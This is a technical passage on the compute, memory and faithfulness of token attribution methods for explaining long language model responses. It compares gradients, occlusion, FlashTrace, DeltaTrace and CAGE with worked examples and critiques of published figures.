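The rows that require the least and the most computation differ by a factor of 100,000, although both use gradients to explain the same response. A response token depends only on the text before it, so its backward pass can skip everything after it. Software that does this narrows the gap slightly, because the passes then cover about 3,500 tokens on average instead of 6,000.

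The last two occlusion methods for the prompt alone, with and without log-probabilities, process the same number of tokens, but generating text is much slower than scoring it. A model can score all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time. At 50 tokens per second, one response takes 100 seconds, and 1,001 responses take about 28 hours unless several run at the same time.

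Companies that sell access to a model charge by the token, and their prices vary widely. At an assumed price of 10 dollars per million generated tokens, one heat map for the case in the last row costs about 50 dollars, plus a smaller charge for reading the altered prompts. If the software picks words at random, the analyst needs several responses to each altered prompt, and generating five for each would cost about 250 dollars.

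### Whether the prompt or the response drives the cost

Occlusion of the prompt and Shapley sampling take more compute when the prompt is long. Regenerating the response takes more compute when either the prompt or the response is long. Separate gradients and separate integrated gradients take more compute when the response is long, because each response token gets its own explanation. A long response doesn't increase the number of passes for a single gradient of the summed log-probability, or for integrated gradients of that sum.

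Which method needs fewer passes therefore depends on the lengths of the prompt and the response. If a question about a 30,000-token document has a 10-token answer, integrated gradients with 20 points needs 200 backward passes to explain each answer token separately, while occluding every prompt token needs 30,001 forward passes. With the 1,000-token prompt, the two methods need about the same number of passes for a 50-token response, and occlusion needs fewer for longer responses.

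The number of backward passes that the gradient methods need depends on the number of tokens the analyst chooses to explain, which can be much smaller than $m$. Suppose a response of 5,000 tokens contains an invented name of four tokens. Computing integrated gradients separately for each token in the name takes 80 backward passes, instead of 100,000 for the whole response.

Each pass also takes longer when the text is longer. Doubling the response to 10,000 tokens lengthens the text from 6,000 to 11,000 tokens. Separate gradients then need twice as many passes, so the tokens processed rise from 30 million to 110 million. Occlusion of the prompt still needs 1,001 passes, and the tokens processed rise from 6 million to 11 million.

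Counting tokens still slightly understates how fast the cost grows. The attention step in each layer compares every token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In a large model, this step usually takes less computation than the rest of the model for texts of a few thousand tokens, but its share grows as the text gets longer.

### What O(MN) and O(N) count

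Papers usually state cost in big-O notation. O($MN$) means the work grows in proportion to $M$ times $N$. The notation leaves out constant factors and doesn't specify the unit of work.

In Pan and colleagues' paper, $N$ is the length of the whole text, including the response, and $M$ is the number of response tokens to explain. The unit is an operation on one of the long lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. They assume that the forward pass has already taken place and count only the work after it. For each of the $M$ explained tokens, a standard method has to compute a score for each of the $N$ tokens in the text. If the model has $L$ layers and its internal lists have $D$ numbers, the full expression is

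$$L \cdot M \cdot N \cdot D$$

The FlashTrace paper derives a complexity of $L \cdot N \cdot (M + D)$ for its own faster method and shortens it to $O(N)$. It drops $M$ because that part of the work consists of adding single numbers, which it treats as negligible. With $M = 5{,}000$ and $D = 4{,}096$, however, the $M$ term is larger than the $D$ term. The method still saves computation, since $M + D$ is about 9,100 and $M \cdot D$ is about 20 million.

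The same paper puts occlusion at O($N$) forward passes, each of which is a complete run of the model over all $N$ tokens. $N$ passes therefore process about $N^2$ tokens. On a long text, occlusion would take thousands of times as much computation as the other method, which a reader could easily miss because both are listed as O($N$).

In the abstract of the conference version, Pan and colleagues give the standard cost as O($|S|^2$), where $|S|$ is the number of tokens in the sequence. This is close to $M \cdot N$ if the response makes up most of the text. With 1,000 prompt tokens and 5,000 response tokens, $M \cdot N$ is 30 million and $|S|^2$ is 36 million. For the 30,000-token document with a 10-token answer, $M \cdot N$ is about 300,000 and $|S|^2$ is about 900 million. So $|S|^2$ describes the cost of explaining a long chain of reasoning reasonably well, but greatly overstates it for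 a short answer.

### Memory

Even a method that needs only a few passes can fail by running out of memory. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models have a fixed amount of memory, often 80 GB each, and the model's weights take up part of it.

During an ordinary forward pass, the software can discard each layer's results, called activations, once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs the activations again, so the software has to keep them for every layer and every token.

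This rough estimate assumes a model with 32 layers whose internal lists each have 4,096 numbers, with two bytes per number. For a text of 6,000 tokens, storing one list per token at each layer takes about 1.6 GB. Each layer produces a dozen or more such lists per token while computing its output, so the activations take roughly 20 GB or more. This amount doubles when the text is twice as long.

Attention can take even more memory. Each attention head in each layer computes a weight for every pair of tokens. If the model has 32 heads per layer, the weights for 6,000 tokens fill about 74 GB. For 12,000 tokens they fill about 295 GB, because the number of pairs quadruples. Modern software usually avoids this by computing the weights in small blocks and never storing them all at once. Methods that use the attention weights in their scores can't always benefit, because they need access to the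 full set.

Pan and colleagues measured this effect with FlashTrace on Qwen-3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and a text of 2,048 tokens. Storing the attention matrices of all layers used a peak of 35.4 GiB of memory. Recomputing each matrix as needed and then discarding it reduced the peak to 13.4 GiB, but the calculation took 42% longer. Liang and colleagues report that DeltaTrace's extra memory grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

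The number of passes doesn't affect peak memory if they run one after another. But software often runs several at once to save time, and then has to hold the activations of all of them. Integrated gradients with all 20 points in one batch needs about 20 times the activation memory of a single point. If the run exceeds the available memory, the analyst can usually fix this by choosing a smaller batch, which takes longer.

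Vectorised code can cause a similar problem. Pan and colleagues point out that simple implementations often build a single table holding $D$ numbers for every pair of an explained token and a context token. With 5,000 explained tokens, 6,000 context tokens and $D = 4{,}096$, this table would take about 246 GB at two bytes per number.

### Measured times for a 5,000-token response

Pan and colleagues timed several methods on a machine with five NVIDIA A800 GPUs and 400 GB of GPU memory in total. In one set of tests, they kept the prompt at 100 tokens and increased the length of the response being explained from 10 to 5,000 tokens. The fastest existing method was Information Flow Routes (IFR), which traces contributions through the model's layers without a backward pass. IFR took over 38 minutes to explain 5,000 tokens, or about half a second per token, while FlashTrace took under 20 seconds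 in total.

The figure of over 10 hours for integrated gradients comes from the introduction to their paper. They don't support it with a table of measurements or say how many points they used. It works out at 7.2 seconds per response token. With 20 points, a forward and backward pass would take 0.36 seconds, which is believable for an 8-billion-parameter model, the size they used in most of their experiments.

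The 10 hours cover 5,000 separate explanations, one for each token. On the same assumptions, integrated gradients for the summed log-probability would take 20 forward and backward passes over the full text, or about 7 to 15 seconds. The higher figure applies if the 10 hours already include savings from shorter passes for the early tokens. This faster method is enough for an analyst who only wants an overall map, but not for one who needs to know why the model wrote each token.

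The same shortcut doesn't work for IFR. Its formula sets negative contributions to zero before the scores are added up, so the average of its separate maps differs from a single map for the summed response. An analyst who wants that average has to compute the separate maps first.

Pan and colleagues had to extend the existing methods to many tokens before comparing them with FlashTrace. To compare accuracy, they computed a separate map for each token of the final answer and averaged the maps. They then discarded the scores of all reasoning and answer tokens and rescaled the prompt scores to sum to one. For occlusion and two related methods, they removed whole sentences instead of tokens, which typically made these methods 20 to 50 times faster.

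These choices make the comparison practical, but as a result the accuracy results and the 5,000-token timings describe different tasks. When only a short final answer needs explaining, the older methods are fairly quick. In a question-answering test with 4,096 tokens of context, IFR took 12.7 seconds, FlashTrace took 9.1, and AttnLRP, an older method that passes scores backward through the layers, took 2.6. FlashTrace was much faster than IFR only when there were thousands of tokens to explain. On another set of questions, tracing every reasoning token separately with IFR took 11.2 seconds on average, against 0.7 for FlashTrace. The paper describes this saving as a reduction "from hours to seconds", which doesn't fit its own numbers.

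Pan and colleagues also could not report accuracy scores for integrated gradients, or for a variant that applies it to attention weights, because both ran out of memory on most of the benchmark texts. Most of these texts had a context of only about 1,000 tokens. By the estimate above, a single point should then need roughly 5 GB beyond the model's weights, far below 400 GB, so the software may have processed many points at once. Occlusion also ran out of memory in the timing tests, even though it keeps no activations for a backward pass, which again suggests that the implementation was partly responsible. The failures show that existing software can run out of memory, but not that these methods inherently need more than 400 GB.

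### Measured cost of a more elaborate method

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, report the time and memory used by a method that combines several scores for each token. The method traces how attention carries information from the token to the target, measures how the model's predictions change when the token is masked, and uses second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. They estimate that HETA takes about 1.4 times as long as methods that use only gradients or only occlusion.

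On one NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, HETA took 520 seconds to process 1,000 examples of 1,024 tokens each with Phi-3, a model with 14 billion parameters, and memory use peaked at 47.0 GB. HETA took about half a second per example, but each example has only one target token. Pramanik and colleagues say that the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of target tokens, so a response of 500 tokens would take over four minutes.

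Counting forward passes suggests that even this is too optimistic. The algorithm Pramanik and colleagues print masks the input tokens one at a time, which takes about 1,000 passes for an example of 1,024 tokens. Each pass needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 29 trillion operations here. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion per second at the precision people normally use for these models, so each pass takes at least 0.09 seconds. The masking alone would take more than 90 seconds per example, but the reported total is 0.52 seconds. They may have used a shortcut that the printed algorithm omits, or many examples may have been much shorter than 1,024 tokens.

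Other figures may also be unreliable. The paper reports a runtime of 455 seconds for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in two places, but gives the text length as 512 tokens in one and 1,024 in the other. Two faster variants of HETA also have the same runtimes at both lengths, so one of the lengths is probably wrong. GPT-J's peak memory at 1,024 tokens is 53.2 GB, more than Phi-3 needed, although Phi-3 has over twice as many parameters.

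The comparisons between versions of HETA on the same model may be more reliable than the absolute times. One version simplifies the second derivatives and processes the text in overlapping windows of 512 tokens. On Phi-3, it reduced the runtime from 520 to 275 seconds and the memory from 47.0 to 30.2 GB, while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.60 to 0.57. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that this version can miss a connection between words that never appear in the same window. That is a drawback for long responses, because a model that reasons for 5,000 tokens may well depend on a condition in the first line of its prompt, and an analyst would want the map to show that connection.

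## Explaining a whole response in a few passes

Taking one gradient of a long response's summed log-probability explains it with the least compute, but gives each prompt token only one score for the whole response. For the translation "Le chien est noir.", these scores wouldn't show that "dog" mattered for "chien" and "black" for "noir".

Opposite effects on different parts of the response can also cancel, as in the earlier example of the two gradients for "black". The analyst can recover some of this detail by computing one gradient for each sentence. If 5,000 tokens make 250 sentences, this takes 250 backward passes instead of 5,000, and an analyst interested in only three sentences needs only three passes.

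The computation needed to explain a summed target depends on when the method does the adding. FlashTrace and DeltaTrace add before computing scores. Pramanik and colleagues define the same sum for a target of several tokens, but HETA computes scores at each target position and then adds them, so its computation grows with the number of target tokens.

### How FlashTrace adds up the targets

FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how much information passes between tokens inside the model, without using gradients.

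For every token, the model keeps a list of numbers called a representation, which starts out as the token's embedding and changes in every layer. In a layer's attention step, each token collects information from the text up to that point. If $x_i$ is the representation of token $i$ before this step and $y_i$ is the one after it, then

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The value vector $v_j$ holds the information from token $j$, and the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ determines how much of it reaches token $i$. The formula shows one attention head, but a real layer has several, each with its own attention weights and value vectors.

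FlashTrace then needs a number for how much a contribution $z$, such as $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, matters to the result $y$. It uses a measure called proximity, which it shares with the older method IFR:

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

The notation $\lVert y \rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values in the list $y$. The proximity of a contribution is how much this sum would fall if the contribution were removed, or zero if the sum would rise. For example, the absolute values in $y = (3, -1)$ add up to 4. Removing the contribution $(2, 0)$ leaves $(1, -1)$, whose absolute values add up to 2, so the proximity is 2. Removing the contribution $(-1, 0)$ instead leaves $(4, -1)$, whose absolute values add up to 5, so the proximity is zero.

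IFR computes the proximity for each target token separately. FlashTrace first adds up the representations of all the target tokens, then adds up everything that source token $j$ contributed to them, and computes one proximity from the two sums. If $S$ is the set of target tokens, the summed contribution is

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

The value vector $v_j$ can move outside the sum because it depends only on the source token, so only the attention weight changes from one later token to the next. Suppose "black" has the value vector $(2, -1)$, and the five tokens of "Le chien est noir." give it attention weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The weights sum to 0.9, so the total contribution is $0.9 \times (2, -1) = (1.8, -0.9)$. This requires multiplying the vector once instead of five times. For a response of 5,000 tokens, it requires one multiplication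 instead of 5,000, and the only remaining work for each response token is adding a single number.

FlashTrace repeats this for every head and layer, and also measures what the other parts of each layer contribute. It then scales the scores within each layer and adds them up, which gives each token in the text one share of the credit.

This is how FlashTrace explained 5,000 tokens in under 20 seconds, while IFR took over 38 minutes. The shortcut loses some accuracy. Pan and colleagues tested it on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that each need several steps of reasoning, and it did 6 to 10% worse on two measures of faithfulness than the exhaustive version of IFR, which traces every reasoning token separately. FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds in that test, and exhaustive IFR took 11.2.

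For a 5,000-token response, much of the time saved comes from computing one map instead of 5,000. Integrated gradients saves time in the same way when applied to the summed log-probability, and takes an estimated 7 to 15 seconds.

### What the shortcut leaves out

Adding up the representations of target tokens can hide a source token's contribution. Suppose two target tokens have the representations $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, and a source token contributes $(1, 0)$ to each. Measured separately, the proximities are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The summed representation is $(0, 2)$ and the summed contribution is $(2, 0)$, which gives a proximity of 0. Pan and colleagues mention this kind of cancellation and say they didn't see it harm their results.

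The formula also contains no log-probability. Proximity measures how much of a token's information reached the response, which may differ from how much the response would change without the token. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on separate tests to show that the two are correlated. FlashTrace also treats the attention weights from the real run as fixed. If a word in the question made the model attend to one paragraph rather than another, FlashTrace credits that paragraph for the information it passed on but doesn't credit the word for directing attention to it.

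Pan and colleagues describe two situations in which FlashTrace works badly. When many tokens each supply a small part of the evidence, it spreads the credit thinly and may leave important tokens out of the top ranks. It can also give formatting and connecting words more credit than their meaning justifies. In these cases, they recommend using the map as a rough guide to where the evidence is and the exhaustive version for detail.

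An even simpler shortcut is to explain only the last token of the response. On long texts with multi-step questions, this found 16% of the relevant prompt tokens, compared with 38% for the full set of target tokens.

### Credit that stops at the reasoning

Even a fast method has a second problem with long responses. When a model reasons before it answers, the answer depends most directly on the reasoning, so the method attributes most of the answer to the reasoning tokens and little to the prompt.

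Pan and colleagues show this with a task in which Qwen-3 8B has to follow a chain of assignments, such as "X1 = 5" and "X2 = X1", scattered among irrelevant sentences. As the model's reasoning grew longer, the share of credit on reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%. Pan and colleagues also measured the share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top 10% of prompt tokens by credit. This recovery rate was 26% when the model answered directly and fell below 10% when it reasoned first. A random ranking would recover 10% on average, so the map was no better than chance for finding the assignments.

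The recovery rate excludes the model's own tokens, so the ranking within the prompt must have got worse; reasoning tokens ranking above prompt tokens can't alone explain the drop. The likely cause is that the reasoning already states what the answer needs, which leaves the prompt tokens with small direct effects that show little about which assignments mattered.

This evidence is thin because the pilot study used a single example. The paper also attributes the recovery figures to AttnLRP in the main text but to occlusion in the appendix.

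*Tokengeist* (2026) offers much broader evidence from a related setting, conversations in which an assistant's earlier turns summarise or transform the text before them. Its benchmark contains 3,970 passages from 685 conversations and records which earlier turns each passage came from, through chains of up to 17 steps. Across four open-weight models, ordinary attribution found 11% to 38% of the sources, while tracing the credit back one turn at a time found 82% to 94%. In both settings, the source reaches the answer through text the model wrote, but earlier turns aren't the same as reasoning tokens, so these percentages don't carry over directly.

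Giving credit to the reasoning is valid, and it helps a reader who is looking for an arithmetic slip in a proof and needs to see the previous step. To find out which condition in the prompt decided the result, a reader needs a map that traces credit back through the reasoning to the prompt.

### Passing the credit back to the prompt

FlashTrace goes further back by repeating its calculation. It first explains the answer, which gives some credit to the prompt and some to the reasoning. It then explains the reasoning, counting each reasoning token in proportion to the credit it has just received. Pan and colleagues call each repetition a hop. If $w^{(k)}$ holds the prompt scores from hop $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the share of credit that went to the reasoning in that hop, the final scores are

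$$w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \dots$$

Hop 0 is the explanation of the answer itself. Each later hop is weighted by the credit that was still on the reasoning when that hop began.

This invented example uses whole sentences instead of tokens. The prompt contains "Ann is 30. Bob is 4 years younger." and a question about Bob's age. The model generates the reasoning "Ann's age is 30. So Bob is 30 − 4 = 26." and the answer "Bob is 26." The table shows the direct credit from each generated sentence to the sentences before it, leaving out the question for simplicity.

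| Sentence to explain | "Ann is 30." | "Bob is 4 years younger." | "Ann's age is 30." | "So Bob is 30 − 4 = 26." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann's age is 30." | 0.90 | 0.10 | | |
| "So Bob is 30 − 4 = 26." | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | |
| "Bob is 26." | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Of the credit for the answer, 0.05 goes to the prompt sentence about Ann, 0.15 to the one about Bob and 0.80 to the reasoning. Within the reasoning, "Ann's age is 30." gets a quarter of the credit and "So Bob is 30 − 4 = 26." gets three quarters.

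The next hop therefore mixes their two rows in those proportions. The prompt sentence about Ann gets $0.25 \cdot 0.90 + 0.75 \cdot 0.10 = 0.30$, the one about Bob gets $0.25 \cdot 0.10 + 0.75 \cdot 0.30 = 0.25$, and "Ann's age is 30" gets 0.45. Multiplying these by 0.80 and adding the earlier scores gives 0.29 for Ann and 0.35 for Bob, and leaves 0.36 on the reasoning. One more hop passes that 0.36 to the prompt as well.

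| | "Ann is 30." | "Bob is 4 years younger." | Still on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| After one hop | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| After two hops | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

In this example, the ranking of the prompt sentences changes only at the second hop. FlashTrace computes proximities for the weighted sum of reasoning tokens instead of averaging rows, so its numbers would differ somewhat. It passes the credit back in the same way.

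### How many hops are enough

Pan and colleagues used one hop in their experiments. Each hop reuses the results of the original forward pass and takes about as much computation as another forward pass, so a few more would be feasible, but they found little benefit from adding them. On MoreHopQA, scores on a deletion test, where lower is better, were 0.127 with no hops, 0.128 with one, 0.130 with two and 0.133 with three. Scores on a second test ranged only from 0.205 to 0.209.

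These numbers don't support their claim that the first hop "significantly improves faithfulness". Over 100 examples, the hop did move credit from the reasoning to the prompt. But a deletion test depends mostly on the order of the prompt tokens, and that order apparently changed little. Most MoreHopQA questions need only three steps or a few more, and recursion may help more when the chain of reasoning is longer.

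Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Evidence* that stopping early can hide evidence that reaches the answer by many weak routes. They work with models that take both images and text. In one of their examples, the important evidence is an officer's cap in a photograph, which appears in the model's reasoning only indirectly, through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 patches of the image. Following the path with the highest attribution put it 51st, and adding up all the paths put it 2nd. This is one example chosen to illustrate a competing method, but it shows the same effect as the table for Ann and Bob.

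Their method adds up paths of every length at once. If the table $W$ contains the direct score for each pair of tokens, and the number $\gamma$ sets how much longer paths count, then

$$\gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself, because influence only runs forward through the text and no path can be longer than the text. The price is a direct score for every pair of tokens. A text of 6,000 tokens has about 18 million such pairs, which FlashTrace avoids by merging the reasoning tokens into one target.

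### CAGE's graph of sentences

Walker and Ewetz's CAGE method, from December 2025, uses essentially the same series with $\gamma = 1$. It keeps the table small by working with sentences.

CAGE uses any ordinary attribution method to score every generated sentence against all the sentences before it. It then sets negative scores to zero and scales each row to add up to 1. The table for Ann and Bob already has this form, and CAGE would give its two prompt sentences 0.61 and 0.39, the same scores as two hops. The usual practice, which Walker and Ewetz criticise, would use only the direct prompt scores of 0.05 and 0.15. For an output of several sentences, it would add up those direct scores and leave out how the sentences influenced each other.

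Keeping the sentences separate lets an analyst inspect the links between them. In one test, a model was given five facts and told to list three, and Walker and Ewetz explained the last two it listed. CAGE gave some credit to the fact the model had listed first, while the simple sum gave it none. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already used. This is plausible, since a model has to take its earlier choices into account to avoid repeating them. On maths questions with irrelevant sentences mixed in, CAGE spread credit more evenly over the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons.

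The restrictions on the table limit what CAGE can show. Because it removes negative scores, it can't show evidence against an answer. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping negative scores and unscaled rows, but such numbers can grow very large or keep changing sign when multiplied along a path. And because every row adds up to 1, the prompt always receives all the credit, even if the model answered mostly from what it learned in training. The scores show how the prompt's influence is divided, but CAGE doesn't report how large that influence is.

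Multiplying shares along a path can also credit the wrong text. Suppose a reasoning sentence says that Ann is 30 and works as a pilot, and the answer uses only her age. CAGE passes credit from that sentence to both of its sources, including the prompt sentence about her job. FlashTrace's hops can make the same error if a token's representation carries several pieces of information. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction for following influence and don't claim that it describes the model's internal computation.

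### How DeltaTrace divides up a measured change

DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, first runs the model twice with the same response, once on the real prompt and once on a reference prompt in which the end-of-text token replaces every prompt token to be explained. It then divides the difference between the response's two summed log-probabilities among the prompt tokens.

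A single reverse pass then works back from the response to the embeddings, as in an ordinary backward pass, but with a different kind of slope. A gradient uses the tangent, the slope at the real input. DeltaTrace uses the secant, the slope of the straight line between the reference and the real input. If a step inside the model turns a number $a$ into $h$, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the reference and real runs, the secant slope is

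$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

The one-input function on which gradient saliency failed shows the advantage. At $x = 2$ its tangent is flat, but the secant from 0 to 2 has a slope of 0.5. Multiplying that slope by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. Integrated gradients needs a series of points to find the same score.

Many steps in a model multiply two numbers that both change, such as an attention weight and a number in a value vector. Suppose the attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value from 1 to 2, so their product rises from 0.2 to 1.2. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the average of the other number. The attention weight gets $0.4 \cdot 1.5 = 0.6$ and the value gets $1 \cdot 0.4 = 0.4$, which add up to the full rise of 1.0. So DeltaTrace, unlike FlashTrace, can give a word credit for changing the attention weights.

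At the end of the reverse pass, each prompt token has a slope $m_i$ for its embedding. Its score is that slope multiplied by the change in the embedding:

$$A_i = m_i \cdot (e_{i,1} - e_{i,0}), \qquad \textstyle\sum_i A_i = F(x_1) - F(x_0)$$

where $F(x_1)$ and $F(x_0)$ are the log-probabilities of the response with the real prompt and the reference. Since these signed scores add up to the measured change, an analyst can add them within a sentence or a paragraph and get a meaningful total.

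This is the completeness property of integrated gradients, without the error from using a limited number of points. It guarantees that the scores add up to the total change, but not that they divide it correctly among the words. A method that gave the entire change to the first word of the prompt would also satisfy it. DeltaTrace's equal split between two changing numbers is a reasonable convention, but another would give the words different scores with the same sum. The scores also depend on comparing the prompt with a row of end-of-text tokens, which is an unusual input for a language model.

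DeltaTrace handles the reasoning tokens without hops. When the target is the full response, a prompt word gets credit for making the reasoning more likely as well as the answer. None of that credit goes to the reasoning tokens, because they are the same in both runs. A single gradient of the summed log-probability has the same advantage. But with the full response as the target, every reasoning token counts, including those in a line of thought the model later abandoned. FlashTrace's hops weight the reasoning by its importance to the answer. DeltaTrace and FlashTrace can therefore disagree when most of a model's reasoning didn't affect its final answer.

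### Time and memory

Liang and colleagues timed DeltaTrace and one-hop FlashTrace on 16 examples with Qwen3-8B. They ran each method three times per example, took the median and added up the 16 medians. The totals were 11.40 seconds for DeltaTrace and 12.16 for FlashTrace, or about 0.7 and 0.8 seconds per example. With so few examples, a 6% gap isn't strong evidence that either method is faster.

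Peak memory was 18.76 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.49 GB for FlashTrace. The model takes up about 16 GB of each total if each parameter needs two bytes, so DeltaTrace added less than 3 GB and FlashTrace more than 5 GB. FlashTrace's memory use depends on whether it stores the attention weights or recomputes them.

DeltaTrace keeps its extra memory proportional to the length of the text by working through the attention weights in small blocks and recomputing one layer at a time. The amount of arithmetic in ordinary attention layers still grows with the square of the length. The same is true of FlashTrace, because it also needs a forward pass and has to add up the attention weights.

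Some newer models avoid part of this overhead by replacing many of their attention layers with linear attention, which carries a running memory from token to token. DeltaTrace has rules for passing credit back through that memory, and Liang and colleagues applied it to one such model, Qwen3.5-9B.

### Who still has to pay

The table compares the work needed to produce one overall explanation of a 5,000-token response to a 1,000-token prompt, assuming 20 tokens per sentence. The method in the last row doesn't need the model's weights.

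| Method | Work | Scores | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient of the summed log-probability | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Depends on the variant | Weights |
| Integrated gradients with 20 points | 20 forward and 20 backward passes | Signed | Weights |
| FlashTrace with one hop | 1 forward pass and 2 attribution passes | Never negative | Weights |
| DeltaTrace | 2 forward passes and 1 reverse pass | Signed, with a known total | Weights |
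| Occlusion of every sentence | About 300 forward passes | Signed, for every pair of sentences | Log-probabilities |

An overall map of a long response no longer takes hours for people who have the model's weights, such as its developers or anyone working with an open-weight model. Making a separate map for each of the 5,000 response tokens still takes thousands of passes, because FlashTrace and DeltaTrace both save time by merging the tokens into one target.

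Without access to the model's weights, the main way to reduce computation is to work with sentences instead of tokens. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriCoT, the method in the last row. It removes one sentence of the prompt or response at a time, measures how the log-probability of every later sentence changes, and fits a linear formula to the results. The 300 passes process about 1.8 million tokens, compared with 36 million for removing every token separately. They also produce a table of each sentence's direct influence on every later one, which is the kind CAGE needs to trace credit back to the prompt.

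Like occlusion in general, AttriCoT needs log-probabilities for text that the analyst supplies. An analyst who can see only the model's responses can't use any method in the table.

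## Checking the scores against the model

A heat map for "noir" may highlight the colon in "Translate to French:" because the method made an error or because the model oddly relies on the colon. The analyst can find out which by masking the colon and rescoring the response. If "noir" becomes much less likely, the map is right about the colon. If nothing changes, the map is wrong. This check has to come before any comparison with human reasoning, because comparing a wrong map would only measure the method's error.

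Checking one token is easy, but a map can have thousands of scores. Nobody knows the correct scores for a real prompt, so researchers have to test the map's scores indirectly.

### Deletion curves

In a deletion test, the analyst masks the prompt tokens from the highest score to the lowest and recomputes the likelihood of the original response after each step. If the ranking is good, the response becomes unlikely early on. Pan and colleagues mask another 5% of the prompt at each of 20 steps and call the area under the resulting curve RISE, where lower is better. Liang and colleagues describe the curve as scaled to start at 1 for the complete prompt and end at 0 when every eligible token is masked.

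In this example with invented numbers, the analyst can mask only five words of the translation prompt. The table compares a good ranking with a poor one.

| Words masked | Good ranking masks | Log-probability | Height of curve | Poor ranking masks | Log-probability | Height of curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | −0.3 | 1.00 | | −0.3 | 1.00 |
| 1 | dog | −4.3 | 0.60 | The | −0.4 | 0.99 |
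| 2 | black | −7.3 | 0.30 | is | −0.8 | 0.95 |
| 3 | French | −9.8 | 0.05 | French | −3.3 | 0.70 |
| 4 | is | −10.1 | 0.02 | black | −6.3 | 0.40 |
| 5 | The | −10.3 | 0.00 | dog | −10.3 | 0.00 |

The log-probability falls by 10 in total, so a fall of 4 takes the curve from 1 to 0.60. Each step covers a fifth of the words, and its area is 0.2 times the average of the heights before and after it. For the good ranking, the areas add up to

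$$0.2 \times (0.80 + 0.45 + 0.175 + 0.035 + 0.01) \approx 0.29$$

The same sum for the poor ranking is 0.71.

RISE can compare two methods on the same prompt and response, but it doesn't measure quality on an absolute scale. Pan and colleagues tested three methods on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. When the context grew from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, RISE improved from 0.036 to 0.025 for FlashTrace, and also improved for the older methods, from 0.059 to 0.040 for IFR and from 0.383 to 0.232 for AttnLRP. They conclude that FlashTrace stays reliable as the context grows, but the scores probably improved because the same evidence fills a smaller share of a longer text, so a single 5% step can mask more of it.

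RISE also doesn't account for the size of the scores, which a heat map shows as strength of colour. Magnitude-aligned scoring, or MAS, compares the height of the curve with the share of credit on the words still visible. It adds the difference to the height, up to a maximum of 1, and then computes the area under the new curve. Suppose a map with the good ranking gives "dog" 40% of the credit, "black" 30%, "French" 26%, "is" 3% and "The" 1%. With "dog" masked, 60% of the credit is left and the curve's height is 0.60, so MAS adds nothing. The MAS is 0.30, almost the same as the RISE. A map that gives the same five words 90%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% has the same RISE but a MAS of 0.43, because it exaggerates "dog".

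(The formula in Pan and colleagues' paper uses the share of credit already masked, which would penalise a perfect map. Liang and colleagues describe the test with the share still visible, and both papers give the older methods the same MAS scores, so the printed formula is probably a slip.)

### Results on Qwen3-8B

Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with five older methods on 13 tasks. It had the lowest RISE, or tied for it, on 12. Its lead over IFR was often tiny, such as 0.113 against 0.115 on a task of finding four hidden numbers. On MAS, IFR did better than FlashTrace on 6 of the 13 tasks. The paper's claim of "superior faithfulness" is therefore better supported for the order of the tokens than for the size of their scores.

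Liang and colleagues then tested DeltaTrace on the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues released. DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, it beat FlashTrace on RISE in 9 tasks and on MAS in 12. The table shows RISE for four of the tasks on Qwen3-8B. MATH consists of competition maths problems.

| Task | Occlusion of sentences | AttnLRP | IFR | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
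|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| MATH | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Finding eight hidden numbers | 0.499 | 0.377 | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the older methods. Nguyen argues that a faithfulness test should mask only the tokens that could receive credit, hold everything else fixed, and measure the same number that the map explains. The deletion test here measures the probability of the full response, including the reasoning. DeltaTrace's maps explained the full response, but the older methods' maps explained only the final answer. DeltaTrace's lead was largest on MATH, where most of the response is a worked solution, so part of the lead probably comes from this difference in what the maps explained.

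A test on 133 Python exercises suggests that scores can depend heavily on which part of the model's output a method explains. FlashTrace got a RISE of 0.013 when explaining all of the code the model had written, while IFR got 0.710 when explaining only the last line.

### Planted evidence

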